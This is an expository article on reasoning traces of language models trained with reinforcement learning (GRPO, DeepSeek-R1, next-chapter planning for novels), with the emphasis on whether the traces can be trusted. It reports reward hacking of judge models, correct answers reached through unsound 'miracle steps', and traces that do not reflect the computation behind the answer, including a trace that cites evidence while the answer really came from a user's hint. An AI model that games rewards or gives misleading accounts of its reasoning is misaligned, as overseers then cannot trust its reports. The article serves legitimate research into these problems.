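# Reasoning traces of language models trained by reinforcement learning on long-narrative tasks: what they show and how far they can be trusted

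## How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning trace, and what trusting one could mean

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For a mathematics problem, the trace may contain the algebra that leads to a number. For a question about a novel, it may contain a list of scenes, a guess about a character's motive and a conclusion. Many current models write such traces because their developers trained them with reinforcement learning. In this family of methods, a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first did this mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. Since 2025, researchers have also tried it on long-narrative tasks: planning the next chapter of a novel, finding plot holes, describing characters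 from whole books and writing very long texts.

A trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and it may be one. But the usual training method does not require it to be, because of how that method assigns credit.

### Tokens and written steps

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token in a text is. Tokens are units of text, often shorter than a word. Software picks one of the possible tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this loop for the transformer, the network design behind essentially all large language models. A real transformer can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is called the context window, and the paper gives 256,000 tokens as an example. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer,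 and often only a pair of tags in the text separates them.

Written steps matter because a model's output becomes part of its input. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential operations one pass can perform, however hard the question is. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, later passes can build on it.

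In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute. They also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. Shallow models learned one of these, modular addition, without written steps, because parallel computation handles it well. The other three seem to need one operation after another, as in composing permutations, which resembles following a pea under five cups through a long series of swaps. On these tasks, models that wrote steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while models that didn't write steps needed great depth or failed.

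The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that adding steps gives a model little extra power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but a good deal if it grows in proportion to the input. The same paper cautions that all such proofs show what a network could compute with the right internal settings, which training may not find. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) add that many problems require search, where each step depends on the result of the last and the number of steps can't be set in advance. A model can lengthen a written trace as the search continues, but it can't extend a single pass through its layers.

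The extra computation need not be in the words. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that transformers solved two hard algorithmic tasks with a row of meaningless dots in place of a chain of thought, but could not solve them when they had to answer immediately. Teaching a model to use the dots took special, very detailed supervision, so the result looked somewhat artificial at the time.

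Later models show the effect without such teaching. In a test described in the post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained filler such as a run of numbers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi went from 27.3% to 35.6% on an addition task, and DeepSeek from 61% to 70% on a task about letter positions. A large Qwen model improved slightly on the letter task but not on the addition task. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, because each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions. The model therefore cannot use those filler positions to process the question.

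These gains on narrow tasks are modest, but they show that extra tokens can help a model compute regardless of their content. A trace can therefore improve an answer without describing how the model reached it.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the narrative experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an unfinished output will score. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same question with one another.

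1. The model writes a group of G outputs to the same question q. Each output contains a trace and an answer. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question.
2. A rule or a scoring model gives each output a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

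4. Training adjusts the model so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}L_{i,t},\qquad L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

Here L is the contribution of token t in output i, n_i is the length of output i in tokens, and θ represents the model's adjustable parameters. The ratio ρ is the token's probability at that position under the current model, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated the outputs. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely.

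The clip limits how far one batch of outputs can move the model. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its output has a positive advantage, the formula rewards raising the probability to 0.12 but no further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. In DeepSeekMath the model took a single update after each round of sampling. At that point the model being updated is still identical to the one that produced the outputs, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. It can take effect when training takes several updates from the same outputs.

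The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. D measures how far the model's probability for a token has moved from the reference model's. It is zero where the two agree and positive where they differ, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty discourages the model from increasing its reward by producing text very different from what it wrote before.

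A small example makes the credit visible. A model writes four outputs to one question. The first ends in the right answer and scores 1, and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the population form that divides by the number of outputs, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+3\times 0.25^2}{4}}=\sqrt{0.1875}\approx 0.433$$

The first output's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each of the other three gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero, as a group's advantages always do.

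Suppose the first output is 500 tokens long. The formula for A has no token index, so all 500 tokens get the same advantage of 1.73. These include the sentence that solved the problem, but also a false start that the model abandoned, a harmless arithmetic slip, and every "so" and "wait". Every token in the three failed outputs gets −0.58, even where a trace was sound until its last line. *DRACO* (2026), which proposes a finer method, explains that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this uniform credit follows whenever the reward depends only on the finished output. In their analysis, GRPO can learn which outputs were good, but it can't learn from a single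 output which parts of that output were good.

The same arithmetic determines which questions the model learns from. If all four outputs fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing apart from the drift penalty. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO automatically concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. However, their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division raises the advantages on questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. If eight of sixteen outputs succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87, which applies to its whole trace, including any part that was luck.

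Later versions change several of these details. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two well-known ones: Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which loosens the clip and averages over tokens instead of outputs. The original formula divides by each output's length, so a token in a long output counts for less than one in a short output. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most training libraries now average over all tokens in the group. None of these changes adds a check on the trace itself, and the signal still comes mainly from the final result.

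### What an outcome reward leaves unchecked

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines it as a reward of zero at every token except the last, and contrasts it with step-level rewards, which score each step of the reasoning as it ends. DeepSeekMath tried both. In its step-level version, a separate model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Scoring individual steps is resource-intensive and error-prone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made GRPO famous, trained its first model on the correctness of final answers and a format check, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

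Unsound reasoning that an outcome reward fails to catch is easiest to see in mathematics. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators read the output of a small model trained with an outcome reward. They collected correct answers reached by unsound reasoning and sorted the faults into six kinds. In one illustration, a solver reduces 16/64 by striking out both sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4. In what they call a miracle step, the correct result appears after a derivation that does not lead to it.

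Mang and colleagues also made the model answer without a trace. For problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of fault. They suspect that the model had seen some of the answers during its original training. Because 64 candidates is a lot, the test does not establish that the model had the answer ready in each case, but it makes it plausible that the answer sometimes came from somewhere other than the derivation. An outcome reward reinforces a correct answer equally in either case.

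Larger models had the same fault to a lesser degree. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers to them all came from unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were unsound. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures can't serve as general error rates, and both models date from 2025.

There is a good argument on the other side. An outcome reward checks no step, but sound reasoning ought to reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and over many groups that difference adds up. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and p the share of traces that are correct. For large groups the expected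 advantages are

$$\text{correct trace: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{incorrect trace: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α exceeds β, training favours correct traces on average. Wen and colleagues supported this with a comparison of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training of the GRPO type. A smaller model judged the traces. Training raised the chance of finding at least one solution with both a sound trace and a right answer, for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

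The theorem and the miracle steps are compatible because training can favor correct traces on average while still reinforcing some incorrect ones. If correct traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), incorrect traces do so 30% of the time (β = 0.3), and half of all traces are correct (p = 0.5), the mean reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.49. A correct trace then has an expected advantage of about +0.61, and an incorrect one about −0.61. But an incorrect trace that reaches the right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, the same as a correct trace with that answer.

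The argument has two limits when applied to novels. It assumes that α is larger than β, which is a reasonable guess for mathematics but needs separate evidence wherever the reward is only a rough stand-in for quality. It also concerns traces that are logically accurate and complete, and such traces can still have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

### Correct, grounded, readable, faithful

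"Can one trust the trace?" is really several questions, and a trace can pass on one and fail on another.

A trace is correct if its steps are sound and its conclusion follows from them. Nwadike and colleagues call such a trace "valid", and require that each step hold by the rules of its field and that the steps agree with one another. An incorrect trace can still reach the right answer, as in the example of the struck-out sixes.

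A statement is grounded if the source text supports it. A reader would want to check this first for a claim about chapter 12 of a novel, but it is rarely in question for a self-contained equation.

A trace is readable if a person can follow it. Training on answers alone does not guarantee readability either. For example, DeepSeek's first model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace.

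A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues describe faithfulness in terms of the intermediate information the model relied on. Because faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the model, it cannot be established by comparing the trace with the novel or checking its logic.

Suppose a letter disappears from a locked study in a novel. In chapter 3 the housekeeper, Marta, receives a key to the study. In chapter 20 she burns an envelope, and in chapter 31 she admits the theft to her sister. A user asks a model who took the letter and mentions suspecting Marta. The model writes a trace that cites the key, the envelope and the confession, and it answers that Marta did it. The trace is correct, grounded and readable, but it is not faithful if the model named Marta because of the user's remark and the three scenes played no part.

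Small changes to the case show that a trace can have some of the other properties without having them all. If the trace cites a lie that Marta told the police, and the novel has no such scene, that statement is not grounded. The trace may still be faithful if the invented lie led the model to its answer. If the trace rests the whole case on Marta's key, and the gardener had a key too, the statement about the key is grounded but the inference is incorrect. A trace that reads "M: key 3, env 20, conf 31, so M" could be correct, grounded and faithful, but most readers would understand little of it.

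Papers on stories and summaries often use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, which is agreement between a text and its source. A high "faithfulness" score in such a paper may therefore be no evidence that the trace reflects the model's computation. The housekeeper trace, for example, would score perfectly for groundedness even though it doesn't reflect the model's computation.

### Why long narratives are a harder case

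Most of what researchers know about reasoning traces comes from studies of short questions with short answers. Narrative tasks differ in ways that affect both how models are trained and how their traces are checked.

The most obvious difference is length. For their experiments on planning the next chapter, Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, collected 30 recent books of 67,000 to 214,000 tokens, with a mean of 139,000. A book that long fills much or all of many models' context windows, and a person needs a long time to check a trace against it. Researchers may therefore give the model something shorter. Gurung and Lapata used an outline, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one, and another language model wrote several of these. Checking whether a trace is grounded then means checking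 both that its statements agree with the summary and that the summary is right about the book.

The evidence is also scattered, and much of it is implied. A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs in a few lines, but a novel may establish a character's jealousy without using the word, through a pause in chapter 4, a change of subject in chapter 15 and a gift that never arrives. When a trace names the jealousy, no single sentence in the book confirms that inference, and careful readers may disagree about whether the book supports it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking reasoning steps mechanically where possible and treat a judge with a list of criteria as a weaker fallback, but in narrative work such a judge is often the only option.

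The reward is also harder to define for narrative tasks, because many do not have a definite answer, such as whether a story contains a planted contradiction. Gurung and Lapata call the correctness of a story ill-defined, and researchers usually judge story quality by asking people which of two versions they prefer. GRPO still needs a numerical reward for every output, so researchers must choose a stand-in, such as how much a plan helps a model predict the chapter that the author wrote. The algorithm then works as in the example with four outputs, spreading the advantage evenly over a trace that may discuss dozens of scenes. If good reasoning about the plot raises the stand-in score only slightly, α and β are close together and the indirect pressure towards correct traces is weak.

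Given the book and enough time, a reader can judge whether a trace is correct, grounded and readable. Testing whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model, and there are two main kinds. In a planted-hint test, researchers put a clue to the answer in the prompt, keep the cases where the clue changes the answer, and check whether the trace verbalises the clue, which means including a statement that it had an influence. In an altered-step test, they delete, corrupt or rewrite part of the trace and check whether the answer changes. They assume that if the model depends on a step, changing that step should affect the answer.

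Both methods were developed on short questions and are harder to apply to novels. An experimenter can easily plant a user's stray remark about Marta and look for it in the trace, but a novel is full of hints that no experimenter put there. Altering a step has a different problem, because if a dozen scenes point to the same culprit, removing any one of them from the trace may well leave the answer unchanged, even when the model used all twelve.

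## DeepSeek-R1: the structure of traces trained with GRPO

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, that made long reasoning traces common. OpenAI's o1 had used such traces earlier, but OpenAI kept them and its training recipe private. DeepSeek let anyone read the traces and published the models' weights and a description of the training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher called R1 "quite influential". R1 is old by the standards of late 2026, but most of the narrative experiments use GRPO, the algorithm that trained it.

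R1's traces open with phrases such as "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" and are full of "hmm" and "wait", so a reader can easily take them for a person thinking aloud. How much this style reveals about the model's reasoning depends partly on where the style came from.

### R1-Zero: a template and two rewards

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, without first showing it worked examples. It put every question in a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer, with a separate pair of tags around each part. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team specified only this structure to see what the model would write within it.

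The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, software compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside the tags. The team chose not to use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because a model in large-scale training tends to find outputs that exploit the judge's flaws, a problem called reward hacking. The team also named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

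Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the outputs grew steadily longer. The researchers also counted occurrences of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count was five to seven times higher by the end of training than at the start. "Wait" barely appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one output from partway through training, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

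DeepSeek's researchers present these changes as a model developing its own problem-solving strategies. The accuracy gain is large and real, but the growth in reflection is harder to interpret. The traces were getting longer, so a higher count of reflective words doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share of the text. At step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model began using "wait" much more often at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether its strategy changed or it was responding to the higher limit.

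### What the later stages changed

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, partly because they mixed languages. The base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and a correct answer received the same reward whatever language the trace used. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages to make its traces more readable and to make the model useful beyond mathematics and code. The table shows what each stage added, with R1-Zero for comparison.

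| Stage | What DeepSeek supplied or rewarded | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Correct answers, reasoning inside tags | 77.9% |
| R1, starting examples | Thousands of rewritten traces to imitate | 59.0% |
| R1, first reinforcement learning | Correct answers, one language per trace | 74.0% |
| R1, larger set of examples | About 800,000 outputs to imitate | 78.1% |
| R1, final reinforcement learning | Correct answers, one language, helpfulness and safety | 79.8% |

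The starting examples began as R1-Zero's traces. The team kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team chose this style for the product, because users tend to find a first-person account more engaging. R1-Zero had mostly written "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* states that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

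The language-consistency reward was the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. A 400-word trace with 380 English words would score 0.95 on an English question. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model and found that language mixing grew worse during training without it. Adding the reward kept the traces consistent, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. This reward does depend on the text of the trace, but it measures only the language used, not whether the reasoning is correct.

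The team returned to the base model and trained it to imitate the larger set of examples, which had about 600,000 reasoning outputs and 200,000 others. They kept a reasoning output only if its answer was correct, and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 included creative writing. For some of these 200,000, the team prompted an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a trace before its answer. They asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considered what the user needed.

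One published example responds to a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". Its trace includes the choice of an underwater setting, a comparison of two rhyme schemes and a plan for two stanzas that make the last line a surprise. R1 therefore learned to plan creative writing at least partly by imitating traces in a prescribed style. In the final stage, the network that scored helpfulness received only the response after the trace. DeepSeek limited such preference scores to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

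After these stages, the model still reasoned excessively on simple questions and could mix languages when a user wrote in neither English nor Chinese, as Guo, Yang and colleagues report in the version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that Nature published in September 2025.

### What the base model already wrote

Some of the reflective language was there before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's template, and its outputs already contained "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. This is less surprising given DeepSeek's report that the base model's training data contained a good deal of written reasoning, and that the crawled web pages in it included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues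 found more self-reflection in R1-Zero than in the base model, but responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much the starting model matters. They looked for four behaviours in traces:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails;
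- subgoal setting, or choosing an intermediate target;
- backward chaining, or working from the desired result towards what it requires.

Their task was Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two three-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way, using proximal policy optimisation instead of GRPO. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had already shown all four behaviours more often than Llama.

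To find out whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama briefly on traces that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, it did about as well as Qwen. Traces that displayed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked just as well, while placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%. This is good evidence that, in this game, reinforcement learning can strengthen certain behaviours only if the model already has them. It also shows that a model can learn the form of careful reasoning from examples with wrong answers.

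Late in training, Qwen's traces changed again. The model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. The reward was for solving the puzzle, which the model could do without writing down its evaluations.

Several parts of training shaped the form of R1's traces. The template and the format reward put a separate block of reasoning before the answer. The base model supplied phrases of self-correction, and the accuracy reward made these phrases more frequent and the traces longer. The first-person voice, the single language and the tidy paragraphs come mostly from the later examples and the language reward. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure these contributions exactly, because the training data are not public. But DeepSeek deliberately edited the parts that most resemble a person thinking aloud,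 so those parts are poor evidence about the model's underlying computation.

### The parts of a trace

The most detailed description of R1's traces comes from Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They divided 400 traces into stages, with 100 traces from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions about a supplied passage, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. GPT-4o did the labelling from rules and examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers inspected the results. One of their examples is a school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1's trace goes through four stages:

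1. **Problem definition.** The model restates the question and what it has to find, the total number of bolts.
2. **Bloom.** It breaks the problem down and makes a first full attempt. Half of two is one, so the total is three.
3. **Reconstruction.** It returns to its earlier assumptions. It asks whether "half that much" refers to the blue fibre, then whether it could mean half of something else, and reaches three each time.
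4. **Final decision.** It states that it is confident and gives the answer.

The problem definition was about the same length in all four tasks, and most of the variation came from reconstruction. The first attempt was usually the longest cycle, and later cycles tended to get shorter, except for an occasional long one in which the model tried a new approach. Many short cycles only repeated an earlier check, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. They measured it by counting repeated five-word sequences and found more repetition on harder mathematics problems.

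Re-examination can also lead R1 away from a correct answer. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. R1 first found 720, which is correct. It then got 240 by a different method, and by the twentieth cycle it had reached 480. The model often wrote that it was sure of a result and then checked it again, so its statements of confidence did not predict what came next.

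In the mystery about the missing letter, noticing that the gardener also had a key would be a useful reconstruction, while writing three times that Marta had a key would be rumination. Both might begin with "wait", so a reader has to check whether the new passage adds evidence or an alternative.

Not all reasoning models produce traces with these stages. In an updated version of their study, Marjanović and colleagues compared R1 with Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Qwen3's traces had the same four stages, with a longer first attempt. gpt-oss's traces were much shorter and lacked the cycles of re-examination.

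Researchers have also kept refining the labels. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the four behaviours from the Countdown study but separates them more strictly, counting a step that discovers an error as verification and only a change of course as backtracking. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses the same four as a baseline for testing a newer taxonomy. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes traces by their discourse structure, with operations such as inferring, decomposing and verifying, and notes that researchers disagree about whether traces are meant to resemble human thinking. All these schemes classify text, so a step labelled "verification" may have had no effect on the answer.

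### Whether longer traces are better

Longer traces do not always give more correct answers, as they should if re-examination were generally useful. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of 30 AIME problems and sorted them by length. Across the set, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. In multiplication, the peak appeared only for numbers of seven to twelve digits. R1 always succeeded with smaller numbers and almost always failed with larger ones, whatever the length of the trace. Qwen3 and gpt-oss also had a peak on the AIME problems, and in all three models correct traces were shorter on average than incorrect ones.

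The researchers suggest two explanations. Sometimes the model pursues a wrong approach until it gives up, and sometimes it finds the right answer and then rejects it. The extra length causes the wrong answer only in the second case. In the first, the trace is long because the attempt was already failing. Comparing traces for the same problem rules out differences in difficulty between problems, but can't distinguish these two cases.

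In a second experiment, the researchers intervened directly by cutting R1's traces off after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer at once. On grade-school mathematics problems, where an unrestricted trace averaged 1,388 tokens, they could nearly halve the output with little loss of accuracy. Much of the later trace had low necessity for these easy questions because the answer usually stayed correct without it.

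### The length bias in GRPO

The GRPO formula is one reason training can produce longer traces than a task needs. As the previous section showed, the original version divides each output's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

In the earlier example with one right output out of four, each wrong output had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong output is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000. GRPO spreads the same total penalty over each, so each token of the longer one receives a tenth as much. The correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), sets the advantage to the reward minus the group's mean, which is −0.25 for each wrong output, and divides by a constant instead of the output's length. A constant of 1,000 gives these numbers:

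| | Wrong output of 100 tokens | Wrong output of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, each token | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |
| GRPO, whole output | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO, each token | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |
| Dr. GRPO, whole output | −0.025 | −0.25 |

The comparison across each row matters here, not the difference in overall scale between the methods. Under GRPO, the penalty per token shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer, whereas Dr. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, whatever its length. GRPO also favours short right answers, because it gives each of their tokens more credit. Its net effect on length therefore depends on how often the model fails, and it encourages longer outputs mainly on questions the model usually gets wrong.

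Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With GRPO, outputs kept growing even after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without reducing accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation of the bias. In its experiments with a simpler training method, a model that learned from both right and wrong outputs wrote more than one that learned only from right ones.

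The bias also affected work that did not use GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation that they examined. One was verl, which the Countdown experiments used. The software may have caused some of the growth in Qwen's traces in those experiments, but it would not explain why Qwen did better than Llama, since both models trained with the same code.

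Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that contributions from right and wrong outputs roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect on training. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a later method that computes one probability ratio for the whole output instead of one per token. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from right outputs with learning from wrong ones, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with the corrected formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) nevertheless recommends the correction when outputs grow longer but accuracy does not improve.

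Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured the effect of this change in a simulation with 6,000 questions, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. Under GRPO, 17.0% of the learning signal went to very easy and very hard questions, compared with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. This difference is modest, and it helped GRPO make faster progress on the hardest questions.

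It is unclear whether the length bias contributed to R1-Zero's long traces. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, unlike the original GRPO formula, does not divide by output length. The code used in training may have differed from the printed formula, however.

The bias also affects narrative tasks, even where no answer is right or wrong, because it applies to any output that scores below its group's average. If two plans for a chapter are equally poor and one is ten times longer, the original formula penalises each token of the longer plan a tenth as much. When traces grow during training on stories, researchers need to check which formula they used before crediting the growth to deeper reasoning about the plot.

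### R1 and long inputs

The studies above mostly used short questions. Marjanović and colleagues also tested R1 on long inputs by hiding an invented fact, such as a user's odd theory about the snooze button, in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents. R1 found the fact in 95 of 100 cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model without comparable reasoning training, found it every time. In some failures, R1's trace broke down. One trace began by restating the question, switched mid-sentence to a Chinese explanation of a programming technique, and stopped without an answer.

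Reasoning training helped R1 combine information from several documents, but did not make it the best model at this. On questions with an average of 6,000 tokens of source text, R1 scored 45.2%, compared with 33.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 63.2% for Gemini. Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers. On a programming task with about 17,000 tokens of existing code, R1 and DeepSeek-V3 tied at 36.6%.

R1 also sometimes fails to recall what it wrote earlier in a long trace. The researchers asked it to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then repeat the fact. In 30% of 50 trials, it never stated a fact at the start. In the rest, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. Irrelevant material in the prompt made R1's responses longer. When given a passage that contained the answer to a factual question, R1 used an average of 199 tokens. When the passage was irrelevant, it used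 an average of 1,311, even though it nearly always ended by declining to answer.

These figures are for a model from early 2025, and newer models may do much better. Still, a novel combines these difficulties, since most of its text is irrelevant to any particular question. The facts hidden in the retrieval test were also easier to find than the implied evidence in a novel, because each was a single explicit sentence that stood out from the text around it.

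## Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel from about 6,400 tokens of material on the book instead of the whole text. A second copy of the model then wrote the chapter from the plan. The reward came from the chapter the novelist had actually written, so nobody had to grade the plans during training. Gurung and Lapata call this task next-chapter prediction, and they knew of no earlier work that trained reasoning traces for long creative writing.

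### The task and the data

The planning model reads five kinds of material:

| Material | Source | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch of the whole story | Llama 3.3 70B, from summaries of all chapters | 787 |
| Summary of the story so far | Llama 3.3 70B, from summaries of earlier chapters | 676 |
| Sheets on the three main characters | Llama 3.3 70B, from the text of earlier chapters | 2,073 |
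| Previous chapter | The novel | 2,466 |
| Synopsis of the next chapter | The website SuperSummary | 154 |

The synopsis outlines the events of the coming chapter, so the model mostly has to add detail rather than invent the plot. The sketch covers the entire book, so it also gives the model the ending, which matters in one of the published outputs.

Gurung and Lapata bought 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in their original training. They left out short story collections, and they left out sequels and retellings of older stories so that each book contained all the relevant information. From each novel, they removed the first two and last two chapters and any that were very short or very long. They divided the data by book, with 22 novels (1,004 chapters) for training, 4 (162 chapters) for validation and 4 (181 chapters) for testing.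 Dividing by book means that a model cannot do well on the test by learning the style or plot of a particular novel.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. In each experiment, one copy of the model, the planner, learned through GRPO with 16 outputs per chapter, while another copy, the generator, stayed frozen. Any improvement in the chapters therefore has to come through the plan.

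### A reward from perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Let x be the story material and y the real next chapter, with n tokens. The generator's perplexity on the chapter is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

At this stage the generator doesn't write any text. The software runs the real chapter through it and records the probability it gave to the author's next token at each position. A perplexity of 20 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is one in twenty.

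The software does this once with the story material alone and once with the plan a added. The improvement I is the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity:

$$I=100\times\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)-\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}=100\times\big(1-e^{-\Delta}\big)$$

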